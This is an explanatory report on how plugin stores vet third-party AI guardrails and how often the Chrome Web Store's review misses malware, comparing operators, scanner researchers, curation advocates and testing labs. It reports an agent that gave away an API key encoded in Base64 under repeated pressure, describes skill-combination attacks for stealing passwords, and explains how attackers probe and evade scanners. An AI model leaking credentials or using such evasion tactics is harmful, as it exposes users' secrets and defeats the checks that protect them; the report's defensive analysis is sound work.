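# What store vetting can verify about third-party AI safety plugins

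## What safety plugins claim and what stores check

A guardrail plugin is an add-on that inspects what enters or leaves an AI model and blocks, flags or rewrites it. Developers install guardrails to stop prompt injection (text that slips an attacker's instructions to the model), harmful content, and leaks of passwords or personal data. Some developers write their own, and others get one from an agent store, a public catalogue of add-ons for AI agents or workflow tools, where both large security companies and individual programmers publish. Stores check add-ons before listing them and while they stay listed, a process usually called vetting or store review. The store's label then appears beside the publisher's description of what the plugin protects against, and users have to work out how much of that description the label covers.

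### Guardrail Bridge

Guardrail Bridge is a small plugin of this type for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that takes messages from chat channels such as Discord and acts on them with tools. Users can install it from ClawHub, OpenClaw's store for plugins and skills (folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a task). OpenClaw triggers an event just before it hands a message to the agent. The plugin hooks that event, so every message runs through the plugin's code first.

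According to its ClawHub listing, *Guardrail Bridge*, the plugin checks messages differently depending on its settings. In blacklist mode, it compares each message with a keyword file on the user's own machine, using Aho-Corasick, an algorithm that searches a text for many fixed strings in one pass. In HTTP mode, it sends the message to an outside provider (DKnownAI, Secra or Hidylan) and acts on the provider's verdict. If the verdict is bad, the plugin keeps the message from the agent and notifies the user.

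In both modes, most of the protection depends on something outside the plugin. The blacklist searches for fixed strings from a keyword file, so it misses attacks that use other words or another language. In HTTP mode the guard model, the classifier that makes a guardrail's decisions, runs on the provider's servers. If the check itself fails, for instance because the provider takes longer than the default limit of five seconds, the message goes through unless the user has changed that setting.

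ClawHub published its audit of the plugin on 12 May 2026, with the status "Review". In OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the guide to these labels, that status means that users should read the findings before installing and that the release may still be legitimate. The audit, ClawHub's *Guardrail Bridge* (2026), has four findings:

- The plugin intercepts messages and can stop them before the agent sees them.
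- It may need API keys (passwords for the outside services).
- In HTTP mode it sends the text of the message and a session identifier to the provider.
- It starts when OpenClaw starts and keeps running until someone disables it.

ClawHub treated all of this as ordinary for a guardrail and found no evidence of hidden data theft or destructive behaviour. It also states that ClawScan, its audit system, does not execute the files it reviews. According to OpenClaw, ClawScan mainly tests for coherence, meaning whether the name, summary, requested powers and actual content "line up with what users would reasonably expect". A guardrail has to read every message, so code that does this would be coherent even if it caught nothing.

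The audit does not address missed attacks. Its closest advice is to test the chosen blacklist or provider to check that it does not block legitimate work, but this concerns false alarms and leaves the testing to the user.

### Three claims, one version

A safety plugin may come with three claims. The harmlessness claim is that the plugin contains nothing malicious. The data-handling claim is that it collects and sends only what it discloses. The effectiveness claim is that it provides the intended protection, such as catching 95% of prompt injections.

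ClawHub had some evidence about harmlessness, since any theft or sabotage in the plugin would have to be in its files. For data handling, it could compare the code with the documentation, and both showed that HTTP mode sends messages out. The package's files can't show what DKnownAI does with the text afterwards, and ClawHub tells users to enable an outside provider only if they accept its privacy terms. The audit has no evidence for or against the plugin's effectiveness.

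A review's findings apply to one version at one time. OpenClaw describes its audits as reviews of a release, and the status can differ from one page to the next. The listing for Guardrail Bridge shows "Pass", while the May audit had "Review". The plugin later appeared under a new package name, again with a "Pass". In that second listing, ClawHub's *Guardrail Bridge*, the author makes bolder promises. The older summary referred to "manipulation attempts" and "policy-violating content", but in the newer one, the author offers to block prompt injection, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) and credential theft.

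The plugin's author supports the claim with one test. An agent without the plugin refused a direct request for an API key, but after several turns of pressure it gave the key away in Base64, a simple text encoding. With the plugin on, that last request failed. The test shows that the plugin can stop at least one attack, which its author chose.

The sample settings for outside providers also changed between the older listing and the newer one, from blocking messages when the provider fails to letting them pass. Anyone who copies the newer sample has no protection during an outage. The change isn't malicious, so reviewers searching for malice have no reason to flag it.

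### Reading, running and measuring

Static analysis examines a package's files without running them, as ClawScan does. Dynamic analysis runs the software in a controlled environment and records what it does, such as which servers it contacts. Either can expose theft or an undisclosed connection. Measuring how well a guardrail protects also requires feeding it a set of messages, some of them attacks, and counting the results.

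Suppose a guardrail checks 1,000 messages, 20 of which are attacks. The base rate, the share of bad items among all items checked, is 2%. The guardrail flags 18 of the attacks and 49 of the 980 ordinary messages.

- Recall is the share of bad items that a detector catches: 18 out of 20, or 90%. The other 10% is the miss rate.
- The false-positive rate is the share of good items that it wrongly flags: 49 out of 980, or 5%.
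- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are bad: 18 out of 67, or about 27%.

So nearly three alarms in four are false, even though the guardrail catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags only 5% of other messages. If 200 of the 1,000 messages were attacks, the same guardrail would catch 180 and wrongly flag 40 of the other 800, and its precision would rise to 82%. The claim "catches 95% of prompt injections" is not very informative unless the author also gives the false-positive rate and describes the attacks in the test, because a plugin that blocks every message has a recall of 100%. The same arithmetic applies to a store's own scanner, which checks plugins instead of messages.

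### What Dify checks

Dify is a platform on which developers assemble applications out of language models, tools and data sources. Its Marketplace listed 928 plugins on 31 July 2026, by the count in Dify's *Trust Is Not a Badge* (2026). The submission rules are in Dify's *Publish a Plugin to Marketplace*, which Dify last modified on 9 September 2026. They take a plugin through roughly these steps:

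1. The author builds a package that contains only what the plugin needs in order to run, plus a manifest (a file with the name, version, author and so on), an English README and a privacy policy. The source code must be public. Access tokens, private keys and other secrets must stay out. This is not a theoretical worry, since Dify has come across packages with environment files, which often hold passwords, and with entire development setups inside.
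2. The author keeps dependencies, the outside code libraries that the plugin relies on, few in number and fixed closely enough that others can reproduce the build. Dify's validator looks them up in OSV, a public database of known vulnerabilities.
3. The author can declare the internet domains that the plugin will contact. This is optional. Dify offers it because static analysis cannot discover every address that a program assembles while running or that sits inside a vendor's library.
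4. The author picks one risk label. "Low" is for plugins that call fixed, documented services. "Medium" takes in those that send user content to outside parties, and "high" those that can execute code, reach databases or handle sensitive personal data.
5. Automated checks look for secrets, bundled executables, risky patterns in the Python code and outbound domains, and they test whether the plugin installs. Some findings block the submission. Others are warnings, which a reviewer may take up with the author.
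6. A human reviewer goes through the submission, using the public source code for behaviour that the package alone cannot prove. After approval, Dify validates the package again and uploads it.

By these definitions, a guardrail that passes prompts to an outside service is at least a medium-risk plugin. The label measures how much damage the plugin could do, and there is no equivalent label for how much it prevents.

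Dify does not ask for a detection rate, a false-positive rate or a set of test attacks. The closest requirements in its developer guidelines are that developers confirm, after their own testing, that the plugin "works end-to-end", and that the README contain no exaggerated claims. A guardrail that returns a verdict on every message works end to end even when the verdicts are poor. The ban on exaggeration could in principle catch a claim to block all prompt injection, but a reviewer has no measurements to check the claim against.

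Dify does run submissions, within narrow limits. It lists an install check among its automated tests, and an earlier list of twelve checks, since replaced, ended with a trial installation and a trial repackaging. It also mentions "sandbox-oriented validation" (a sandbox is a sealed-off environment for running untrusted code). None of the published rules call for testing the guardrail with an attack. Dify says that it does not promise zero risk, and that the security grades it is developing apply only to the current version and need a new scan after every upgrade.

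### What n8n checks

n8n is a workflow tool in which users chain together "nodes", each of which performs one step, such as reading an email or querying a model. Anyone can publish a community node on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. In n8n's *Risks* the company warns that such a node has full access to the machine that n8n runs on and can see the data in the user's workflows. It vets some of these nodes and calls them verified. On n8n Cloud, the hosted version, users can install no other community nodes, according to NeuralTrust, a security company with a guardrail node of its own.

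Much of the vetting concerns where the code came from. n8n's *Verification guidelines* require the npm package to link to a matching public repository, with the same author or maintainer in both places. According to n8n's *Submit community nodes*, since 1 May 2026 authors have also had to publish through GitHub Actions, an automated build service, and include a provenance statement, which is a signed record of the source code and build process that produced the package. Otherwise, an author could display clean code on GitHub and upload something else to npm. The statement lets a reviewer confirm that the package came from the code in the repository, but the reviewer must still judge whether that code is any good.

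Other rules limit what the code can do. A verified node may not have external dependencies, read or write files, or access environment variables, where servers commonly keep passwords. Each package should connect to one outside service, and n8n does not currently accept nodes for logic or flow control. The author runs n8n's automated scanner and submits the node, then n8n fetches the package from npm for final vetting. Reviews can take up to four weeks.

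Approval on n8n also seems to apply to particular files. In the n8n forum thread *Self-hosted community edition*, a user quotes the installation code, which looks up a stored checksum (a short value computed from a file's contents) and refuses any package that lacks one.

These limits are stricter than Dify's, and they make it easier to check that a node is harmless, because a small program with no libraries or file access has few places to hide anything. Guardrail Bridge would probably not qualify, because it reads a keyword file, its author recommends keeping API keys in environment variables, and it wraps several unrelated providers. But a node that can't load a library or open a file can hardly run a guard model itself, so it has to send the text to a service elsewhere. The reviewer then sees a short, clean piece of code that forwards messages, while the part that classifies text as an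 attack runs on a server that n8n's rules do not cover.

n8n does not ask for evidence of protection either. Its guidelines call for documentation, proper error handling and a passing scan, and authors should test locally that the node works. A guardrail meets the same standard as a node that fetches the weather.

### Guardrails on the two stores

Several guardrails are available in both stores. Alibaba Cloud's plugin has 1,250 installs on Dify. In the listing, Dify Marketplace's *Alibaba Cloud AI Guardrails* (2025), the company advertises "high-precision risk detection" but gives no figure for precision or anything else.

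OpenGuardrails, with 354 installs, is a free tool that looks for prompt attacks, unsafe content and data leaks. Its Dify Marketplace listing, *OpenGuardrails*, states that data never leaves the user's environment, but the setup instructions on the same page have the user register on the OpenGuardrails platform and fetch an API key. The statement may refer only to people who host the software themselves, which the project allows, but a reader who follows the instructions as written could easily misunderstand it. A reviewer could check where the text goes by reading the code. The project has also announced a community node for n8n. The announcement, *Introducing OpenGuardrails*, offers a simple setup to make a chatbot "unbreakable", which a reviewer could not confirm by reading the code.

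n8n's verified nodes include Prisma AIRS, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, and Zscaler AI Guard, from a competitor. Both scan prompts and responses for threats such as prompt injection. (n8n also has a built-in node named Guardrails, which is its own product.) In *Integrate Prisma AIRS with 1000+ apps and services*, n8n tells users that verification means the integration is "solid, safe, and ready to help", and it repeats the wording in *Integrate Zscaler AI Guard with 1000+ apps and services*. The published rules give "safe" some backing. "Solid", on a page about stopping prompt injection, invites a reading that the rules do not support.

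The Palo Alto service is also available on Dify, through a plugin by Matt Zhang with 802 installs. In the listing, *PANW AI Security*, Zhang disclaims all warranties, then describes scanning user inputs to prevent prompt injection. Dify writes on its company blog that testing shows the plugin "effectively protects" applications, which goes further than its review rules do. It then lists six kinds of threat that the plugin handled in demonstrations, from role-playing prompts to malicious links. These demonstrations show that the plugin can catch such attacks, but not how many it misses.

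The plugin's protection also depends on how the user connects it. In an ordinary workflow, the user has to add a branch that continues only if the scan result includes "allow". For an agent, Zhang suggests telling the model in the prompt to call the scanner before it answers. If the model skips that call, the message goes unscanned.

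## Four views of what store review is worth

Stores check a guardrail's package but do almost nothing to test the protection it provides. Companies that run stores, researchers who study the stores' scanners, security consultants who distrust open markets, and laboratories that test protective products disagree about how much such a review is worth. Most of them took their positions in 2026.

### Store operators

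Store operators argue that several imperfect checks, repeated for each version, keep out most bad plugins, and that users can rely on the result as long as the store admits what the checks leave out. Google reports that in 2025 it kept more than 1.75 million policy-violating apps off Google Play, its Android app store, and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. It runs over 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes and continues to check apps afterwards. Google also credits developer verification, because banned developers who have had to prove their identity can't easily return under another name. The app and account totals count only what Google stopped, so they don't measure what share got through.

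Google's *Staying Safe with Chrome Extensions* (2024) describes how the Chrome Web Store reviews browser extensions. Machine-learning systems look for suspicious behaviour, then a person examines the extension's images, description and public policies. Depending on the results, Google may then review the code more deeply. After publication, it periodically compares what each extension does with what its developer said it would do. If Google finds a severe risk, it removes the extension from the store and disables it in every browser that has it. That power is a large part of the operators' case for store review, since it limits the damage when a review misses something.

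Google said that malware made up less than 1% of installs from the Chrome Web Store in 2024, and conceded that "some bad extensions still get through". The figure covers only the malware that Google found. Google is even more cautious on its help page *Chrome Web Store curation and reviews*, where it says the review "attempts to identify the safety of the item".

OpenClaw adopted a similar approach in February 2026, after attackers began publishing malicious skills on ClawHub. It started using VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that scans files with many antivirus engines. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub computes a fingerprint of each skill package and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has no analysis of the package, ClawHub uploads it, and a language model describes what the instructions and scripts do from a security standpoint. ClawHub approves a "benign" skill automatically,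 puts a warning on a "suspicious" one and blocks downloads of a "malicious" one. It also has every active skill rescanned daily.

The model reads the whole package because many skills include setup steps that users have learned to trust, such as pasting a command into a terminal (VirusTotal, 2026). OpenClaw told users that the scan was "not a silver bullet". A plain-English instruction to do something harmful matches no virus signature, and a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe.

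In June 2026 OpenClaw added SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for hidden instructions, excessive powers and mismatches between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour. A language model now gives the verdict on each skill, based on the findings of three scanners and the skill's origin and moderation history. The three scanners rarely flagged the same skills, which OpenClaw attributes to each one looking for a different kind of risk.

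In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), Koc, Rivera and colleagues at OpenClaw and NVIDIA conclude that no single scanner should decide whether to allow a skill. They treat a finding as evidence to weigh, since a skill with sweeping powers may be legitimate if its author documents them and people use it in the right setting. But frequent scanner errors could also explain the lack of overlap between scanners' findings. The published data can't rule that out, because the labels are ClawHub's own automated verdicts and the human-checked labels are not yet public.

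Dify goes furthest in spelling out the limits. It wants to make risk "visible, testable, and actionable", and the security grades it is developing for each version run from S to C, with "Unscanned" for versions that have no completed scan:

- An S requires a complete scan without high- or medium-risk findings, full information about dependencies, permissions and domains, a verified author and an additional review.
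- A C means a clear risk, such as a serious vulnerability or an undeclared connection that carries sensitive data.

Dify argues that an author's "Official" or "Verified" status can't replace this evidence, because attackers can take over a trusted author's account. It cites the animation company LottieFiles, where attackers used a developer's stolen npm account to publish three malicious versions of a popular package.

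Dify also thinks a new rule should begin as a warning and block submissions only after Dify has measured how often the rule is wrong. It counts a fast response as a success of review. A fake code-editor extension called Prettier Plus was removed within four hours, after six downloads and three installs.

None of these operators says its checks test how well a protective plugin works, and a guardrail that caught no attacks could still get an S rating from Dify.

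### Detector researchers

Some researchers accept that today's scanners make many mistakes but think engineers can fix the causes. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, studied six scanners, including four that public stores use. They judged that the scanners already give "meaningful protection", then read through the errors by hand to find their causes.

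False alarms often came from scanners that flagged a sensitive operation without checking whether the skill needed it. One skill that makes phone calls for the user was blocked for sending its API key to the service that had issued the key, which is how ordinary login works. Other scanners flagged single words such as "ignore" or "system", or treated a file they couldn't read as a sign of malice.

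These causes matter particularly for guardrails, because guardrails need the kind of access that scanners flag as suspicious. A plugin that ships with a list of known attack phrases might even trigger the rules that search for those phrases.

The missed attacks were more surprising. Scanners with fixed rules mostly failed to detect the malicious part. Scanners built on language models usually detected it, but then rated it too mild to block or discarded the finding at a later stage. In one case, a script redirected all future software installations to a different source. The scanner reported that this could bring in tampered packages, but let the skill through because the change did no direct harm.

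Yang and colleagues recommend judging each operation against the skill's purpose, separating attacks from merely careless code, and treating an unreadable file as a source of uncertainty. They also recommend that scanners recheck a finding before dismissing it, and that a model, rather than a rigid points system, decide whether the findings together justify a block. When they added some of this advice to one scanner's prompt, its average F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose in eight of nine test settings. That supports their diagnosis, but they tested on fixed collections of skills, whose authors had no chance to adapt to the improved prompt.

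Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026), in *Scan Before You Install*, trace errors to the order in which scanners work. Some scanners use a lightweight filter to declare most skills safe before a language model reviews them, so any attack that gets past the filter is never caught. Others flag many possible problems but don't check them well enough, and so raise too many false alarms. Their own scanner runs several independent checks, none of which can declare a skill safe, and then tests each suspicion against the source text.

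They also widen what a scanner should look for. An honest author can write a skill that follows instructions from any web page it reads, and two skills that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. In their example, a backup skill copies passwords into a shared folder, and a debugging skill by another author uploads recent files from that folder to a public site. An attacker who gets the agent to run them in that order obtains the passwords without changing either skill.

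Gandhi and colleagues propose a common marketplace run by a neutral party, much like a phone's app store. At present each registry screens only its own catalogue, and nobody screens skills that circulate elsewhere. The neutral party would apply the same criteria everywhere, check every published version, and show its findings, along with how much of the skill the analysis covered, next to users' ratings. The researchers think this is practical because their review of a skill's instructions typically took about five seconds. They add that checks on single skills can't establish that combinations are safe, so combinations need separate analysis and controls while the agent runs. They have not tested their scanner on skills written to evade it.

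### Advocates of curation

Trail of Bits, a security research and consulting company, thinks this last gap can't be closed. The company got malicious skills past the scanners of several stores, then published *The sorry state of skill distribution* in June 2026. The company's argument doesn't depend on the particular tricks it used, which store operators could block one by one.

Much of it concerns who moves last. A scanner is a fixed target. Attackers can submit a skill to it, see the verdict, change the skill and try again as often as they like, while the defender has to be right about every variation. Trail of Bits adds three structural problems:

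- Skills mix code, data and ordinary language in any combination, so there are a great many places to hide something.
- Running a language model costs money, which pushes scanner operators towards weaker models and towards reading only part of a long skill.
- The same instruction can be harmless in one setting and malicious in another. Uploading log files to a certain server is routine inside the company that owns the server and may be theft anywhere else. The files alone don't tell a scanner which case it is looking at.

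The company therefore thinks better scanners would help only "at the margins", because "the trust model is broken at the root". It advises organisations to treat public skill stores as untrusted code and to keep agents that do sensitive work away from ClawHub and skills.sh, another large skill store. It recommends that they instead build a small collection of their own, know where each item comes from, control who can add or update anything, and pin each item to a specific version, so that an installation stays on that reviewed version until someone decides to change it.

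A short list is especially useful for guardrails because a team choosing among three of them has time to read the code and try some attacks. That takes work, and a small company without security staff will end up trusting someone else's collection. Trail of Bits maintains a public one, so it has an interest in the recommendation, although the collection is open source. Curation mostly shifts trust to the people who pick the skills. They can make mistakes too, but an attacker can't test ideas on them thousands of times a day.

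### Advocates of performance testing

Testing laboratories start by asking whether a protective product works, a question the other views mostly leave alone. The most detailed statement of this approach is *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026). The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body of laboratories and security companies, published the draft for review in June. The guidelines cover any product that claims to protect AI agents, whether it is a cloud service or a small library inside the agent, so a guardrail from a store could qualify.

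AMTSO wants testers to begin with the product's own claim and to judge the result for the user, whatever technique the vendor chose. If a guardrail lets a malicious message in but stops the agent from sending out the stolen data, it has done its job. The draft asks testers to proceed roughly as follows:

1. Run each attack without the product, or with the product switched off. If the attack does no harm then, it can't count as a missed detection later. Harmless tasks must also finish normally.
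2. Run the same attacks and tasks with the product on. Record separately whether the product prevented the harm, merely detected it, or missed it.
3. Give the product no credit when the AI model refuses by itself.
4. Measure false alarms and disruption to ordinary work.
5. Repeat the runs where the model's behaviour varies, and report the spread of results instead of a single pass or fail.
6. State the exact versions and settings, what the test left out, and where the results may not carry over.

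The test by Guardrail Bridge's author meets a small part of this standard, since the attack succeeded without the plugin. But the test used one attack and no ordinary messages, so recall and the false-positive rate are unknown.

Two testing companies make the same case to corporate buyers. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) argues that feature checklists, marketing claims and small trial deployments can't reliably show how good a protection is, because AI risks depend on probability, context and behaviour. Dify's demonstrations of the Palo Alto plugin would not meet this standard. SecureIQLab's plan covers attacks hidden in documents, attacks in other languages or encodings, and leaks of personal data, and includes tests for false alarms. The company describes the testing as non-commissioned, with 32 scenarios in all.

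NSS Labs makes a similar argument in a white paper that F5, AWS and Microsoft support. IT Brief UK's *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (2026) reports that the white paper calls for independent validation of guardrails as they run and warns that many corporate AI systems fail basic attack tests. NSS Labs' own method has eight dimensions, including resistance to prompt injection and correct enforcement of policy, and uses hundreds of thousands of attack variations.

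This view also involves commercial interests. Laboratories make their money from tests, and companies whose products would be tested help write the rules. Three contributors to the AMTSO draft work for Gen Digital, which also supplies one of the scanners on skills.sh. Coverage is also limited. SecureIQLab considers firewalls for language models, broader AI security products and web platforms with such protection, but it excludes standalone firewalls for agents. It would probably never test a free plugin by a single programmer.

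### Where the views are compatible

These positions are more compatible than they sound. A company could start with a store's listings, discard any that the scanners flag, have someone read the code of the two or three guardrails that remain, pin one version, and look for laboratory results on the guard model it uses. OpenClaw already agrees with Trail of Bits that a clean scan is weak evidence, and Trail of Bits submitted improvements to a scanner made by Cisco, the network equipment company. The neutral marketplace that Gandhi and colleagues propose would be a sensible place to publish laboratory results, though they don't suggest using it that way.

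Lab tests can't replace the other checks, either. A guardrail might block nearly every attack in a test and also copy every message to its author, so a reviewer still needs to check the claims about harmlessness and data handling. The advice does conflict on whether to use public stores at all. OpenClaw wants users to feel able to install from ClawHub, while Trail of Bits tells organisations with sensitive work to avoid public stores.

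### Where they part

Estimates of how much review misses differ partly because the camps count different things. Google reports what it caught and how much malware it later found. Researchers report the miss rate on a labelled collection, which was 7% for the best detector in Yang and colleagues' comparison. Trail of Bits would object that a miss rate per skill is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can retry. If 20 variations of an attack each had an independent 7% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77%. Real variations aren't independent, so the figure is lower if they share a giveaway and higher if the attacker learns from each rejection. Store operators can make each attempt harder by banning accounts and verifying identities. That does little against someone who downloads an open-source scanner and tests attacks on it privately,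 and all six scanners in that comparison are open source.

Nobody claims that an approval automatically covers the next version. The dispute is over who decides about the update. Google and OpenClaw keep checking after publication and let users receive new versions in the meantime. Dify wants a fresh scan before a new version gets a grade. Trail of Bits wants a person inside the organisation to approve each change, which prevents updates from running before they are reviewed but leaves the organisation on old code until someone approves the new version. That delay matters for a guardrail because an old version may lack defences against newer attacks.

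The laboratories are more confident than they should be that anyone can test effectiveness in a way that lasts. AMTSO itself warns that some test scenarios may be impossible to reproduce, and that a change in the underlying model can stop an attack before the guardrail plays any part. Trail of Bits's argument about fixed targets concerns scanners, but it applies to guardrails too. A guardrail is also a classifier that attackers can probe, so a good score on a fixed set of attacks may not hold against an adaptive attacker, who can try an input, see whether the guardrail blocked it, and try again. Testers can answer that buyers still learn more from an imperfect measurement than from none, particularly about false alarms, which don't depend on an attacker's ingenuity.

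The remaining disagreement is over how a displayed verdict affects users. OpenClaw shows the scan status as one more piece of information, and Gandhi and colleagues want findings shown more widely. Dify worries about "false assurance" and notes that neither an S nor a C is a guarantee, yet its design shows the S in green at the top of the page, where a hurried user may see only the colour. Trail of Bits objects to letting an automated verdict replace judgement at all. Yang and colleagues report that nearly half the skills on ClawHub score badly enough for SkillSpector to recommend against installing them, and users who see warnings that often will probably learn to ignore them.

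Google has decided to retire its "Featured" badge. Bay (2026), in *Chrome Web Store updates*, explains that higher standards across the store have made the badge a weaker signal of quality, and points users to recent ratings instead. Ratings may work well for an extension that changes how a page looks. But users of a guardrail notice when it blocks legitimate messages and seldom learn when it lets an attack through, so a plugin that blocks almost nothing could get excellent reviews.

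## How much the Chrome Web Store's review misses

Most public evidence about what store review misses concerns browser extensions, small programs that add features to a web browser. An extension that blocks adverts or checks links can read every page its user opens, much as a guardrail reads every message. Few users would notice if it also sent those pages to someone else. *Two Heads are Better Than One*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, reports that the Chrome Web Store listed nearly 200,000 active extensions in December 2025. Google publishes a reason for some removals, and an independent archive called ChromeStats keeps copies of much of the deleted code, so researchers can count mistakes that Google later corrected.

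### How Google reviews an extension

Every submission, including each new version, goes through an automated review. According to Google's *Check on your review status*, a person also reviews some submissions, especially those that request sensitive permissions. On the store's help page, Google likewise promises regular manual reviews only for items that pose an increased risk. In 2024, Google described more human review, saying that a team member looks at the images, description and policies of each extension.

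According to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*, reviewers may look more closely at new developers, new extensions, dangerous permissions and large changes to the code. They have to verify that an extension needs each permission it requests. Extensions that request access to all websites take longer to review because they could, for instance, harvest passwords. Google bans obfuscated code, which developers deliberately make unreadable, but allows minified code, which is also hard to read because tools compress it by shortening names and removing spaces. Most reviews take a few days, and some take weeks.

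Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, found that harmless extensions often request access to all websites with a single pattern. Malicious ones tended to list Google's addresses country by country, and a quarter of them listed at least 198 addresses. The researchers suspect that the developers did this to avoid the in-depth review that the single pattern triggers.

Google may also recheck a published extension after users complain. The consequences of a recheck depend on what it finds:

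- For a minor violation, the developer gets a warning and usually 7 to 30 days to fix the problem. Users hear nothing.
- For a more serious one, Google takes the extension out of the store at once, but installed copies keep running. If the developer hasn't fixed the problem after several weeks, Chrome disables the extension and tells the user, who can switch it back on.
- For malware, Google disables installed copies too, and users can't switch them back on.

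Google changed several rules in the summer of 2026. Bay reports that a surge in submissions had lengthened review times, which Google has since brought back to normal. Each publisher can now have only two published extensions by default, though Google will raise the limit on request. Uploads also go through an early test that checks only whether the extension installs. Since 1 August, developers may collect only the data that an extension strictly needs for its disclosed purpose (CyberInsider, 2026). Google also bans extensions designed to get around the guardrails of AI services (*Chrome Web Store policy updates*). The studies below all used data from before these changes.

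### Miss rate and time to removal

Time to removal is how long a malicious extension stays listed before the store takes it down. A store can do well on this measure and still have a high miss rate in review, or the reverse, though people often treat time to removal as the miss rate.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 malicious extensions to each of two stores. Store A rejects 990, a miss rate of 1%, but takes two years to find the other ten. Store B rejects only 500, a miss rate of 50%, but removes the rest within a day. The harm depends on how many people install the extensions before the store removes them, which neither the miss rate nor the time to removal measures.

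Researchers outside a store can't see what it rejected, so they can't calculate its miss rate. They can measure the average time to removal, but that leaves out malicious extensions that were never caught. The average can also rise as a store improves, because when the store starts finding and removing old malware, it adds many long removal times.

### Google's own figure

Google can see which extensions it rejects, and in 2015 its staff published a detection rate of 96.5% for WebEval, the system Google had built to find malicious extensions (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions*). Over three years Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of everything developers had submitted. It removed half of the malware within 25 minutes of its creation, and fewer than 100 malicious extensions escaped immediate detection.

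A detection rate of 96.5% implies a miss rate of 3.5%, but only among the extensions that Google came to recognise as malicious. Any malicious extension it never recognised would be counted neither as caught nor as missed. The figure is also more than ten years old. Google's 2024 statement that malware made up less than 1% of installs can't replace it, because that share falls whenever legitimate extensions become more popular, even if reviewers miss as much malware as before.

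The 25 minutes and the long stays that later researchers found come from different samples. Jagpal and colleagues counted everything that developers submitted, including what Google caught almost immediately. The later studies could count only what reached the public store, so they mostly describe the cases that were hardest to catch.

### Look-alikes of removed extensions

Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024), in *Did I Vet You Before?*, looked for extensions that Google should have recognised from their similarity to ones it had already removed. They crawled the store every day from March 2020 to March 2024 and collected 366,617 extensions, along with Google's labels for the ones it had taken down. Their tool reads each extension's code and runs it in a simulated environment to record the browser functions it calls. It also records the extension's declared settings, then groups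 extensions that behave alike. The researchers assumed that an extension closely matching one Google had removed probably breaks a rule too, and they acknowledge that this is a strong assumption.

They found 6,444 groups, containing 100,957 extensions, in which Google had taken down at least one extension. Google had taken down 72% of the extensions and developers had withdrawn another 11%, leaving 17,021 still in the store. Google had taken down every extension in only 22% of the groups.

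Google also seemed to learn little from its own removals. About 86% of the extensions in these groups, counting those since removed, appeared later than the first member that Google took down. Although Google's policy is to suspend accounts for repeated violations, 663 publishers with several past takedowns still had a suspect extension in the store.

The 17,021 extensions are 17% of the total, but there are two reasons not to treat that share as a miss rate. The first is that the matching tool makes errors. Moreno and colleagues tested it on 220 pairs of extensions that they had sorted by hand. Its precision was 85.4%, so about one in seven of its matches was wrong, and its recall was 80%, so it missed one in five true matches.

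The second reason is that most of the look-alikes may be harmless. In the 65 largest groups, about 2,400 extensions were still listed. These included 717 kiosk apps (which show one web page on a public screen), 370 old-style apps (which do little more than open a link), 300 games and 242 repackaged Android apps. Moreno and colleagues found it hard to tell whether the kiosk apps, old-style apps and Android packages broke any rule.

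New-tab extensions, which show a wallpaper whenever the user opens a tab, made up 83% of those 65 groups. Most are low-value clutter, though some can log browsing habits. In June 2021 Google banned developers from flooding the store with near-copies of them, and it had since removed almost all of those in the largest groups. At least 571 remained in the whole store. So new-tab extensions account for over a third of the 100,957 and much of the republishing, but few of the 17,021 still in the store.

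Moreno and colleagues reported 180 extensions to Google after checking each by hand. Of these, 23 were empty extensions published from Google's own corporate accounts, and those soon disappeared. The researchers had received no official response when they published.

### How long malware stays

Of the extensions that Google took down, 59% had been in the store for more than a year and only 13% for less than a month. These removals include spam and other violations unrelated to security. Moreno and colleagues found that the median time from the release of the offending version to its removal was 282 days for extensions Google labelled as malware, 443 days for minor policy violations and 743 days for other policy violations. The figures for policy violations probably overstate Google's delay, because they can include time before the relevant rule existed. For a wallpaper extension from 2019,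 that could be two years.

Hsu and colleagues studied 10,426 extensions that Google had removed as malware between July 2020 and May 2023. On average, 380 days passed between an extension's last update and its removal. They call this a lower bound because the malicious code may have been there before the last update, though some extensions turn malicious only through an update. The average is higher than the median in the other study partly because a few extensions stayed in the store unusually long. TeleApp, for example, was last updated in December 2013, and Google found malware in it in June 2022.

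About half of the malicious extensions had no user ratings. The rest had a median score of 4.997 out of 5, compared with 5 for harmless extensions. Fake reviews could explain some of this, but Hsu and colleagues doubt that they were widespread, because so many of the extensions had no reviews. On this evidence, the ratings that Google now recommends users check don't indicate whether an extension is malicious.

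Hsu and colleagues also found signs that Google reviewed near-identical extensions one at a time. Nine screenshot tools shared the same background code. Google removed three of them for policy violations in January, February and March 2023, although none had received an update in that period. Comparing code would have pointed reviewers to the others when Google removed the first. Reviewers would still have had to check each one, because the same code can be harmless in an extension that lacks the permissions to use it. The researchers found one such case, a harmless extension with the same code as a malicious cryptocurrency wallet.

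### What another store missed

Moreno et al. and Hsu et al. both relied on Google to decide what counts as malicious. Chaudhry et al. compared Google's decisions with those of Microsoft, which runs a separate store for its Edge browser. They used 6,000 pairs in which a developer appeared to have published the same extension in both stores, and picked out the pairs whose Chrome version Google had removed as malware. Then they compared the code structure of the two versions, ignoring variable names, and checked the closest matches by hand.

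The researchers confirmed malicious behaviour in 13 Edge extensions, 11 of which were still available when the study period ended in March 2025. Those 11 had almost 134,000 users and had stayed in the Edge store for an average of 551 days after Google removed their counterparts. One, a screen recorder for "privacy-conscious users", sent the user's Facebook cookies, the small files that keep someone logged in, to an outside server every two days. In December 2025 they reported seven extensions that were still malicious, and Microsoft removed five of them within a day.

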